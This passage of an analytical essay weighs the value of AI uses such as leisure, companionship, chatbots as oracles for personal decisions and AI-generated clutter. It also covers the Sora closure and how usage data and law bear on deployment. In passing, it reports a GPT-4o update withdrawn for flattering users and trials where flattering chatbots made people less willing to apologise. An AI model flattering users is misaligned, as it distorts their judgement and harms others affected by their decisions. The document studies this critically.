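Images and other media make up almost 9% of ChatGPT messages, and stories and role-play add more use that is mainly for fun. Such use can be worthwhile even if it achieves nothing else, as a trip to the cinema can. It is better judged by whether people enjoy it more than what they would otherwise have done with the time. Altman's proposed test for Sora, whether users feel better off after six months, is similar.

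The evidence on how AI affects leisure generally is better. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used web-browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. They compared households whose browsing before ChatGPT suggested they would find it useful with similar households that had less use for it. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing to about four and a half times its previous level, while time on productive tasks such as studying and job-hunting stayed the same.

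Households used ChatGPT mainly alongside productive websites, so Blank and colleagues conclude that it made online chores faster and that people spent the time saved on leisure. They count this as a gain in welfare, which it is if welfare is judged by what people choose to do. But the browsing records can't show whether people were happier, and they may later regret an extra hour of scrolling.

The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. Among the households in the study, a fairly large difference in expected usefulness (one standard deviation) raised adoption by only 2.5 percentage points, and the method attributes the differences in leisure browsing to those few extra adopters. If households with more use for ChatGPT were already shifting even slightly towards leisure for some other reason, the estimate would be far too high. The records also leave out phones, where people do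 much of their browsing.

### Companionship

In a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Most of these people used general chatbots rather than apps made for the purpose. Whether researchers find that such use helps seems to depend on how long they follow people and what they compare it with.

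The best evidence that AI companions help comes from short experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than activities such as watching YouTube. In another experiment in the paper, people felt less lonely after using a companion for a week. Feeling heard explained much of the effect.

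Longer trials are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students each texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with the AI worked no better than keeping the journal.

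Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation but had no clear effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being after four weeks. People assigned to discuss their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics. They did about as well as people in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. This suggests that the emotional conversations did neither harm nor lasting good, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the emotional-conversation group and the single-conversation group.

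*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that found no significant differences between text and voice or between personal and impersonal conversations. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these comparisons can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for about a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single survey question. Chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Loneliness may therefore be a cause of chatbot use as well as a result.

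*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who remained heavily involved spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The link was very weak. A difference of one standard deviation in how intensely people used the app at the start was associated, through continued use, with a difference of 0.03 in well-being a year later. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show whether using the app led people to spend less time with others or whether they used it because they were already alone.

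The effect probably differs from person to person. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions, although they might do badly anyway. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, reports stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver a structured course of therapy. Open-ended companionship often seems to comfort people for an evening but do little for their loneliness over months. That comfort still has some value, especially for people who had nobody to text.

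### Letting a chatbot decide

People also ask chatbots to settle personal questions that have no correct answer, such as whether to leave a partner. Cheng and colleagues call this using the model as an "oracle" and distinguish it from asking for options or arguments on both sides. In two public collections of conversations, over 90% of requests to interpret someone's behaviour or judge whether something was right treated the model as an oracle, compared with around 45% of requests about what to do.

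Among the 52 people who donated their histories, oracle requests per person more than doubled each year. The share of all messages that were oracle requests stayed about the same, because people were using chatbots more for everything.

After seeing an analysis of their own histories, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more. Only 6 leaned towards having a chatbot tell them what to do, while 22 preferred help reaching their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. Judged by what people say on reflection, a good deal of this use looks poor, but the analysis had just sorted their requests into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", which might have made them feel a little guilty. The question about how much they used AI also covered all their use, not only personal decisions.

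Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people made worse decisions, but other trials give some reason for concern. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises several, including one in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. In another, which Cheng and colleagues also cite, flattering advice reduced people's intentions to act helpfully towards others. People who had discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot were less willing to apologise, so some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel.

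But people have long used coin flips and tarot cards for such questions, and these can help. Someone who feels disappointed when the coin lands on "stay" has learned that they want to leave. A chatbot's answer could help in the same way, and writing out the problem may make it clearer. Cheng and colleagues argue that a chatbot's detailed, confident answers leave people less room to work out what they want than a vague oracle does. That seems likely for big decisions, but someone who lets a chatbot choose how they spend a free evening loses almost nothing.

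### Content that costs other people time

Some uses benefit the user only by making other people worse off. If a marketer saves ten hours by having AI write an article with no useful content, and 200 people each spend five minutes reading it, the readers lose nearly 17 hours in total. A survey of what users would give up would count only the marketer's gain.

Two theoretical papers show how such harms could outweigh the benefits. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a model in which each extra piece of AI content makes good material slightly harder to find. Cheaper AI lowers prices but leaves society worse off overall if readers are sensitive enough to the clutter. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model people who work in pairs and share the benefits equally. Using AI can make sense for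 each person while lowering the quality of what everyone produces, because future AI systems learn partly from AI output and get worse. Both results depend on the papers' assumptions, and neither paper measures whether this is happening.

Low-value AI use already burdens scientific publishing. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on the website arXiv before peer review. In July 2026, in response to a growing number of AI-generated submissions, arXiv clarified that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). A similar website for the social sciences paused new papers about AI for 90 days, with some exceptions, after it received record submissions and many poor AI-generated papers.

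If AI brought such a site 20,000 extra papers a month, and a moderator took five minutes to check each one, the checking would take about 1,700 hours a month, or the work of ten full-time staff. Readers would also have to search through more papers to find the good ones. But how many of the papers written with AI are worthless is unclear. Some are presumably good work that AI helped people finish sooner.

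Measuring the share of AI-written papers wouldn't show how much AI use is of low value. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library mentions research that found signs of AI use in up to 22% of computer science papers, although only 1% of a sample of 200 disclosed it. False alarms can distort such figures, as they do counts of harmful use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and flags 22% of a collection. The true share is 20% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written papers, but only about 9% if it wrongly flags 15%.

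Even a perfect detector of AI-made material would not measure how much of it is of low value. A chemist who has a chatbot correct the English in a careful paper leaves much the same traces as someone who generates a worthless one. The same is true of text and video elsewhere online, so a high share of AI-made material does not by itself mean a high share of low-value use. That share also doesn't measure how many people see the material, and a large number of unwatched videos waste less human time than one popular video.

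### The range under each standard

The four standards give very different ranges:

| What counts as low value | Estimated share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Would give up all AI for a month for $1 | 27–44% | US users |
| Would give up all AI for a month for $20 | 56–58% | US users |
| Would like to use AI less | 44% (31–58% allowing for chance) | People who use AI for personal matters |
| Trials of similar use found no clear benefit | 0–25% | ChatGPT use |
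| Costs other people more than it is worth to the user | Unknown, probably well under 30% | ChatGPT messages |

The higher figure for $1 (44%) comes from Collis's survey, and the average and median for March 2026 imply the lower one (27%). People who rarely use AI are the most willing to give it up, and they send few of the messages, so neither figure is the share of use that is worth so little.

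The 25% for trials combines tutoring, health questions and emotional support, where at least one good trial found that chatbot users did no better than other people. It is a generous upper limit on low-value use, because most of those trials used older models and some people clearly do benefit. For most of the other 75%, such as editing an email or looking up a fact, little comparable evidence shows whether people end up better off.

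The last row is only an upper limit. Writing and media make up about 30% of ChatGPT messages, and most content that wastes strangers' time would be in those categories, but much of the writing is people improving their own text, often for a single reader. Mass-produced content is also more likely to come through an API, which these statistics don't cover.

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, since some are shares of people and others are shares of messages, and the same use can be of low value by one standard but not by another. Researchers could narrow the first range a great deal by paying people to give up one kind of use at a time. If people who make images would stop for $1 a month but wanted $50 to stop asking about their health, researchers would learn far more about the value of each use than they could from any survey about AI as a whole.

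## Does a gap between cited and actual uses weaken the case for deployment?

A gap between cited and actual uses weakens a developer's stated case for releasing a system, but it doesn't show that the release does more harm than good. Whether it does depends on the combined value of all the uses, and on whether the developer could have delivered the cited benefit without opening the system to everyone.

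### The argument from the gap

A developer may justify releasing an AI system by citing a benefit such as curing cancer, when only a small share of the system's use serves that benefit. Critics conclude that the benefit justifies only that share, and that the developer needs a separate justification for the rest.

Many people made this argument when OpenAI launched its video app, Sora, a week after Altman had suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might cure cancer. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* reproduces a post on X with two parody quotes attributed to Altman, one demanding trillions of dollars "to cure cancer" and the other launching "AI slop videos marketed as personalized ads". In *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*, Griffin (2025) wrote that OpenAI and Meta, which had just launched a similar app, had "seemingly delayed their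 mission to cure diseases" in favour of six-second videos.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, used the gap as evidence of what OpenAI believed. He argued that if the company still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon, it would not be chasing "a quick buck" from advertising beside fake videos. This is less convincing, because a company that needs enormous sums for something more ambitious might also seek advertising revenue. OpenAI had evidently not given up on science either, since by October 2026 it had a model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems.

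The promise that AI will cure cancer can be used to justify releasing AI quickly, as well as releasing it at all. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), if the promise is true, anyone who wants to slow AI down is "essentially letting people die". A benefit that very few users are working towards can then be a reason to release AI quickly for every other use.

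The weak step is the conclusion. The cures count in favour of the whole release, including the videos, only if cancer researchers can't have a good model unless everyone else has it too. Otherwise, the other uses need a separate justification. Developers have several replies, most of which concern one of these two possibilities.

### Everyday help is a benefit too

The simplest reply is that the other uses are good too. Piper (2026) asks in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* where the promised scientific progress is, but she has also defended products with smaller aims. Demsas (2026) quotes her in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* discussing a billboard for a service that balances cloud infrastructure. The service won't cure cancer, Piper said, "but it's good", and the world is good because many things each make something a little better. Some critics of the industry partly agree. Molly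 White, who objects to AI companies' "false or impossible promises", finds the tools handy in the way an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern can be.

Demsas answers that an ordinary business needs to offer only small benefits because its risks are small. AI could disrupt jobs and schools, and some of the people building it warn that it might kill everyone. If the risks are as great as they believe, small benefits such as better emails can't easily justify them.

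Everyday help is also a better argument for the models that already provide it than for new ones. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models small enough to run on a powerful personal computer could replace those in data centres. The test used about a million single questions, nearly half of them from WildChat. At least one of the small models successfully answered 88.7% of the questions, and the best single model averaged 71.4%. For the WildChat questions alone, at least one model succeeded on 97.8%.

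That test was generous to the small models. It counted a question as answered if any of them succeeded, but in practice a program would have to guess which model to use. For chat questions, success meant that an AI judge rated the answer at least as good as one from a larger open-weight model, rather than one from a leading commercial system. Long conversations and agents' work are harder. Still, if a laptop can handle everyday requests such as planning dinner, those requests are a poor reason to build a 10-gigawatt data centre.

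A better model might help ordinary people in other ways, for instance by asking a patient about a symptom they forgot to mention. Everyday help therefore gives developers some reason to keep improving their models, but the benefit of a better model should be measured against what people already have.

### Rare uses and the total

Advanced science makes up well under 1% of ChatGPT use, but a use can be rare and still provide most of the value. A single proof or drug target might be worth more than a million recipes. The question then becomes one of arithmetic:

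net value = sum over uses of (number of uses × (benefit − harm))

Benefit here means the improvement over what the person would have done without the system, and harm includes harm to other people. Take an invented system with a million uses:

| Kind of use | Number | Net value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very valuable | 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyday | 999,800 | $0.50 | $499,900 |
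| Harmful | 100 | −$20,000 | −$2,000,000 |
| All uses | 1,000,000 | | −$500,100 |

The release loses about half a million dollars. If each harmful use did $5,000 of damage instead, the release would gain about a million, and it would break even at just under $15,000 per harmful use. The usage distribution is the same in every case, so someone with a perfect usage log couldn't tell whether the release was a good idea without also knowing how much damage the harmful uses did.

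The total value also stays the same when everyday use shifts between equally valuable purposes. For example, a chart of usage would look quite different if 100,000 of the everyday uses changed from recipes to birthday poems. Another 100 very valuable uses would add a million dollars to the total but would hardly show on the chart.

The total still depends on how much each everyday use is worth. If each were worth $1 instead of 50 cents, the version that shows a net loss would come almost exactly to zero. A dollar is not an absurd figure, because AI was worth an estimated $116 billion a year to Americans in July 2025, when they were sending ChatGPT about 120 billion messages a year, which works out to just under $1 a message. A typical message is probably worth less, because the estimate covers all AI tools and most of the value comes from a minority of users.

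A developer who justifies deployment by rare successes also has to count rare disasters, and publicizing a good proof is easier than finding out what happened to a fraud victim. The value of the successes is also open to dispute. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly aligned incentives hold back cures more than a shortage of intelligence does. If she is right, a brilliant answer to a cancer researcher's question may be worth much less than it seems, because the researcher will still spend the next few years waiting for data.

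Adding up benefits and harms also lets one person's gain offset another's loss. A woman whose photograph Grok altered was not compensated when a mathematician finished a proof with AI. Many people would say that a large enough benefit can justify small risks to strangers but not knowingly leaving a feature open to that kind of abuse, so a positive total doesn't settle whether deployment is justified.

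### Consumer revenue and the Sora dispute

Altman replied to the post on X that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build "AI that can do science", and that almost all of its research effort was going into AGI (Griffin quotes the reply in full). He added that it was also nice to show people new products, "make them smile", and hopefully make some money given the cost of computing. Friar later made the same argument from revenue about OpenAI's whole business.

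Sora was a bad example. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but that downloads had fallen by 45% by January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Sora cost around $1 million a day while its users fell from about a million to 500,000. If the cost stayed the same as people left, OpenAI was spending about $60 a month on each remaining user, three times the price of a $20 ChatGPT subscription.

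On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the end date for the API. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed before either company paid the other.

Altman introduced Sora as a way to help pay for AI that does science, then closed it because it was using computing power that such AI needed. He said OpenAI had to concentrate its computing power on "automated researchers and companies", according to Business Today's *“I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026). OpenAI had also considered putting Sora into ChatGPT, but decided against it partly because it might encourage addictive use. At launch, Altman had promised to judge the app by whether most users felt better off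 after six months. OpenAI announced the closure about a week before then, and Altman gave resources as the main reason.

The closure of the Sora app, covered in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), supports both sides a little. The critics were right that the app did not pay for science. But OpenAI withdrew a product of doubtful value fairly quickly, which is what people who defend releasing products and learning from them say should happen. Withdrawal doesn't undo every harm, and civil-society critics complained that OpenAI had offered no redress for those that would outlast the app.

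The failure of one product is weak evidence about ChatGPT subscriptions or programming tools, which bring in far more money. Business customers alone may bring in enough to pay for the research. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) interprets the closure as part of a move away from showy consumer products. This suggests that a company can drop some of its least useful services without giving up the research they were supposed to support.

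Some valuable science also costs little to compute. Dubach (2026) estimates in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost less than $1 million, about the cost of running Sora for a day. The estimate covers 11 days of training on 128 specialised chips. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the decades of laboratory work that produced the data, so the full cost was much higher.

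AlphaFold supports the idea that ordinary business can pay for science. Cleo Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, notes that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google because Google promised to let it focus on scientific research. But Google's money came mostly from search advertising, so funding this science didn't require a consumer chatbot.

### Can a developer release a model for some uses only?

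The same general model can write a limerick or check a statistical test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that many dangerous capabilities also have good uses, and proposes blocking the misuse while keeping the benefits available. On this view, a gap between cited and actual uses is unavoidable and fairly innocent, much as people don't generally object to the electricity grid because most of its power goes to places other than hospitals.

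Developers release products as well as models, and they can leave out a feature, limit an account or ask who the customer is. OpenAI closed its video app but kept ChatGPT. X restricted image generation through Grok's account but did not restrict text replies. Neither company needed to offer pictures or videos of real people to keep a promise about cancer research.

Developers can also vary access by user. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three approaches for AI with strong cybersecurity skills: promoting wide access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with a few exceptions for carefully vetted defenders. Where access is limited, developers might give priority to people whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. Varying access this way serves the cited use, defence, much more directly than a general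 release does. The report accepts that strict vetting loses much of the wider benefit, since a small hospital's only IT worker may never get through it.

Separating uses by purpose is harder than separating them by feature or by user. A request for a fake bank message may come from a security trainer or a thief, so a filter that reads only the request will sometimes get the purpose wrong. Developers have even less control over open-weight models, because once people have downloaded the files, the developer can't withdraw a feature or check who is using the model. Release is close to all or nothing for these models, which is a reason to be more careful before releasing them.

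### Does present use predict later use?

In the same reply on X, Altman recalled that people had greeted ChatGPT with "who needs this and where is AGI". Hassabis gives better evidence that early doubts can be wrong. He told Abram that Google had fairly similar systems when ChatGPT came out, but that the people building them were so aware of the flaws that they didn't realise how many uses others would find. Summarising and brainstorming proved useful even with a model that made things up. If the developers could not predict this, usage in the first year is not a reliable guide to usage in the tenth.

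Uses can also change quickly once people have the system. Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half within a year.

But change doesn't have to favour the cited uses. The share of ChatGPT messages for work fell by more than a third between July 2024 and September 2026, and half of Sora's users left within months. Harmful uses can grow too, as harmful uses of Grok did within days of Musk sharing a picture.

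If a small share of use today never counts against a promise because the share may grow later, no usage data can count against it. A developer could avoid this problem by saying in advance how much use, or what result, it expects by a certain date. Even then, valuable uses that may emerge later are a reason for wide access now only if people have to try the system to discover them. That seems to have been true of everyday chatbots, but it is less obviously true of drug discovery, where researchers already have a long list of problems they want to solve.

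### Would the cited benefits survive narrower access?

Hassabis told Abram that he would have preferred the last stages of AGI research to be a careful international effort, like the particle physics laboratory CERN, even if it took ten or twenty years longer. In the meantime, specialised systems would have provided cures, materials and new sources of energy. AlphaFold shows how this could work. DeepMind used it to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins and put them in a free database. By Hassabis's count, more than 3 million scientists now use AlphaFold, and they could do so without a chatbot being released to the public.

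Hassabis also sees advantages in what happened instead. Competition has made progress faster, the public can get used to AI in steps, and millions of users find problems that a company's own testers miss. Faster progress helps the good uses but leaves less time to deal with the bad ones, and he calls the race "ferocious". Only public adjustment and testing clearly depend on wide access, and even testing might need thousands of varied users rather than hundreds of millions.

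General models can also serve scientists directly. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme offering free access to the company's most capable models. It began with 10,000 places in summer 2026 and is due to reach 100,000 through 2027. Applicants must verify that they belong to an eligible university and describe their research, and each can invite up to four colleagues. The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research, about what Sora would have cost in eight months at the reported rate.

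The programme would take up very little of ChatGPT's traffic. If all 100,000 researchers sent 66 scientific messages a week, the average for participants in OpenAI's study, the total would be 6.6 million, or about 0.03% of all messages. Their share of computing power would be larger, because they use expensive models for long tasks. But judged by message count, a company that wanted only to help academic scientists could do so with a tiny fraction of its present users.

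It is less clear whether the programme would help enough of them. Even at full size, its places would equal only 8% of the 1.3 million people who use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week. It accepts only degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity, which leaves out company laboratories, many smaller colleges and anyone working alone. OpenAI says the benefits should not be concentrated in "a few companies and well-resourced labs", which is a sensible argument against relying on a programme like this one. The places are also free because other customers pay. The programme shows that a developer can direct access towards a cited use, but not that it could afford to offer access only for that use.

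Some discoveries may come from people whom no committee would have chosen. Demsas mentions a man who used ChatGPT while seeking a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer. As a dog owner, he would not have qualified for the academic programme. She writes that the chatbot helped him find the right people, machines and techniques, though it did not make the drug or cure the dog.

The invented case from earlier can show how much such people matter. Suppose that vetting reduces everyday uses to 10,000 and harmful ones to 5. The result depends on how many of the 100 very valuable uses survive:

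| Kind of release | Net value if each harmful use costs $20,000 | Net value if each costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General | −$500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Narrow, keeping 90 valuable uses | $805,000 | $880,000 |
| Narrow, keeping 30 valuable uses | $205,000 | $280,000 |

When harm is severe, the narrow release is better even if it loses 70 of the valuable uses. When harm is milder, the general release is better in both cases, partly because it keeps the small everyday benefits that the narrow one loses. A developer who cites cures as a reason for general access therefore needs to show that many of the people likely to find them would otherwise lack access, or that the harm is modest.

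Other cited benefits need different kinds of access. Everyday help has to reach nearly everyone, but older or smaller models might provide much of it. Tutoring every student also requires access for huge numbers of people, but schools could provide it through a system designed for tutoring. Such a system would be closer than an ordinary chatbot to what worked in the Harvard trial. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes similar tiers for AI in general. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously. People using more capable systems for research would have to register, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful ones, with their use fully recorded.

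Such a scheme would depend heavily on how good its vetting was. OpenAI could get some idea of this from its existing records by checking how many of the people who ask ChatGPT advanced scientific questions use a university account, and whether those without one ask less promising questions.

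## How should usage data inform deployment decisions?

Usage data is most useful for deployment decisions if the developer writes down before release which results would make it change its plans. Otherwise the developer can interpret almost any figure as a success. No law in the European Union or California requires a developer to publish its usage distribution, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have other tasks.

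Usage data can change a decision before release, during a limited release, after general release, and when a company considers restricting or withdrawing a feature. For example, a hypothetical company might want to add a homework tutor to its chatbot for pupils aged 13 to 17, and justify it as a way to give every student a tutor.

### Before release: a written forecast

The company should forecast what pupils will do with the tutor and how much harm it will cause, and say how it will respond if the forecast is wrong:

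| Forecast | Threshold | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils try the work themselves | Own attempt in at least 60% of sessions | Redesign the tutor |
| Pupils learn more | Scores on a test without AI at least 0.05 standard deviations above those of similar pupils | Don't widen the release |
| Serious harm, such as encouraging self-harm, is rare | At most 1 in 100,000 sessions | Restrict the part responsible, and withdraw the tutor if two restrictions fail |

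A gain of 0.05 standard deviations is small. It would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile.

AI companies already set thresholds in advance for dangerous abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Outsiders could challenge a claim about tutoring in the same way if the company had published a forecast.

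Nobody has used the feature yet, so the forecast must rely on tests and similar products. People testing themselves with ChatGPT included their own attempt in 58% of conversations, so 60% is a modest goal. A company that wanted to be sure of passing might choose 20%. Publishing the figures behind each threshold would make it easier to spot one set too low.

### During a limited release

A limited release lets the company compare people who have the feature with people who don't. Suppose 20,000 pupils volunteer, and the company gives a random half the tutor for ten weeks. Pupils with the tutor make their own attempt in 64% of sessions, more than forecast. But on a test without AI, they score 0.02 standard deviations below the other half, with a margin of error of 0.03.

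The company should not widen the release, although usage alone would have seemed to justify doing so. It changes the tutor to give hints instead of answers and runs a second trial. This time the pupils score 0.08 higher, and even the low end of the margin of error reaches the threshold.

Rare harms are harder to rule out. If 10,000 pupils each have three sessions a week for ten weeks, that makes 300,000 sessions. The chance of seeing no serious case in *n* sessions, when the true rate is *p*, is

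(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance that reviewers find no cases is about 5%. If they find none, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, provided that the reviewers would have caught every case and that the sessions are independent. If reviewers catch only half of the cases, the company can rule out only rates above 1 in 50,000. A trial with 1,000 pupils would provide very little evidence about whether the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

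A trial's results also depend on the season. Rutgers University found that questions about schoolwork rise in late August, fall by half over the winter break and fade in summer, so a trial that began in June would mostly measure uses other than schoolwork. Volunteers are also likely to be keener than other pupils, and a trial in cooperative schools won't attract many people looking for ways to abuse the tutor.

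### After general release

Suppose 5 million pupils now use the tutor three times a week. A rate of 1 serious case in 100,000 sessions means 150 serious cases a week. The company needs to consider that number as well as the rate, and it may decide that 150 is too many even though the tutor has met its threshold.

The weekly count will vary by chance. If the true average is 150, most weeks will have between 126 and 174 cases. An alarm at 180 would go off by chance about once every two years, while a lower one would go off more often and staff might start to ignore it. These figures assume that people check the cases the classifier flags, because false positives could otherwise far outnumber the real cases.

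The share of sessions with an attempt is much easier to track. A random sample of 10,000 sessions a week measures it to within about one percentage point. If it stays below 60% for two months, the company revisits the design.

But once that share becomes a target, the product team can raise it without helping anyone. If the tutor refuses to answer until the pupil types something, "idk" will count as an attempt, and the share might rise to 95% with no change in learning. The best protection is a second measure that the team can't easily influence. The company could keep the tutor from a random 1% of pupils for a term and compare test results. This trial would be expensive and some parents would object, but its result is the only figure in the table that directly tests the cited use.

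Logs also omit much of what users do with an answer. In the Rutgers panel, people asked ChatGPT for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Some people surely check answers elsewhere without telling ChatGPT. But these figures give little evidence that users follow a warning to "check important information", so a company should test such a warning before counting it as a safeguard.

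### Restricting or withdrawing a feature

In the third month, reviewers confirm 210 serious cases in a week. In 140 of them, a pupil working late at night had stopped asking about homework and started talking about their feelings. Based on this pattern, the company could limit the tutor to schoolwork after 11pm and have it direct pupils in distress to a helpline, rather than withdraw it.

To find out whether the restriction works, the company has to look beyond the tutor. Suppose the tutor's cases fall from 210 to 90, but cases involving the same pupils rise by 70 in the company's ordinary chatbot. Across the two products, cases have fallen by only 50. Some pupils may also have moved to another company's chatbot, where the company can't count their cases, and others may have lost a conversation that was helping them.

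Restricting a random half of accounts first would give better evidence of the effect. If the danger is obvious, though, the company should restrict everyone's access at once, even though it will learn less.

Setting the thresholds also requires a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how many serious cases, if any, slightly better test scores for 5 million pupils would justify. Writing the limit down beforehand makes that decision visible and harder to change once the product is earning money.

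### Disasters too rare to count

This approach doesn't work for catastrophic misuse. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*). If a chatbot caused three such disasters a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of a year with none. A year without a disaster therefore can't rule out a rate of almost three a year, even if people sent billions of harmless messages.

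Average use also reveals little about the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would have almost the same usage distribution as one that couldn't. Developers therefore have to test for that ability before release and use the results to decide who gets access. A low share of suspicious use is no reason to relax a safeguard against mass killing. Usage logs can still help investigators find people who are trying to cause a disaster, but that requires searching for particular accounts rather than looking at averages.

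### What companies have done with usage data

Anthropic has described several changes it made in response to usage data. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio found harmful content that the company's safety classifiers had missed, sometimes because the user had asked Claude to translate it. Clio also found harmless conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and Anthropic used these to reduce false alarms. When Clio revealed the network of accounts producing search-engine spam, the company removed the accounts.

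Anthropic also used Clio during the launch of "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, to look for any abilities and harms that its extensive earlier testing had missed. It reports that the results helped it improve its safeguards during the rollout, but it does not say what it found or what would have made it stop the rollout. Anthropic excludes some accounts from this monitoring, including those of trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep.

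OpenAI has linked at least two decisions about GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, to usage data. In April 2025 it released an update after small-scale tests suggested that users liked it, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it made ChatGPT too flattering. The small-scale tests had measured users' approval, which was the wrong thing to measure. Claude's users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their judgement.

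In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is good evidence that the retirement would affect few people, but it doesn't measure how much they would miss the model. Surveys suggest that a minority of users accounts for most of AI's value, and people who keep choosing an old model may be especially attached to it.

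Other decisions were less clearly based on usage data. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, but it cited news reports and questions from regulators, not its own usage figures. Altman proposed a test for Sora in advance, then closed the app for a different reason. No company seems to have published a usage threshold for a feature, missed it, and changed the feature as promised.

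### What the law requires

Existing laws require developers to publish what a model is *for* more often than what people do with it:

| Law or code | What developers must publish | What regulators or researchers can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Intended tasks, on request; reports of serious incidents with the most capable models |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | A summary of the safety documents, where needed to manage risk | A description of how the model has been used and is expected to be used |
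| EU Digital Services Act | Number of EU users; risk reports from the largest services | Data for approved researchers, from the largest services |
| California's SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions; the safety framework of large developers | Reports of critical safety incidents |

The code of practice comes closest to requiring companies to report how much of their systems' use goes to each purpose. But the description it requires goes to the EU's AI Office, and a company could presumably meet the requirement in a few paragraphs without giving any percentages.

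The Digital Services Act gives outsiders their best legal route to data, but lawmakers wrote it for online platforms and search engines. A private conversation with a chatbot is neither, though a chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. The strictest duties apply only to services the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of these, so the law applies more easily to the images Grok posted there than to anything people made privately in Grok's app.

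California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. However, the evidence concerns extreme events. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident", reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and certain kinds of deception by the model. A case in which a chatbot encouraged one user's delusions would not normally qualify.

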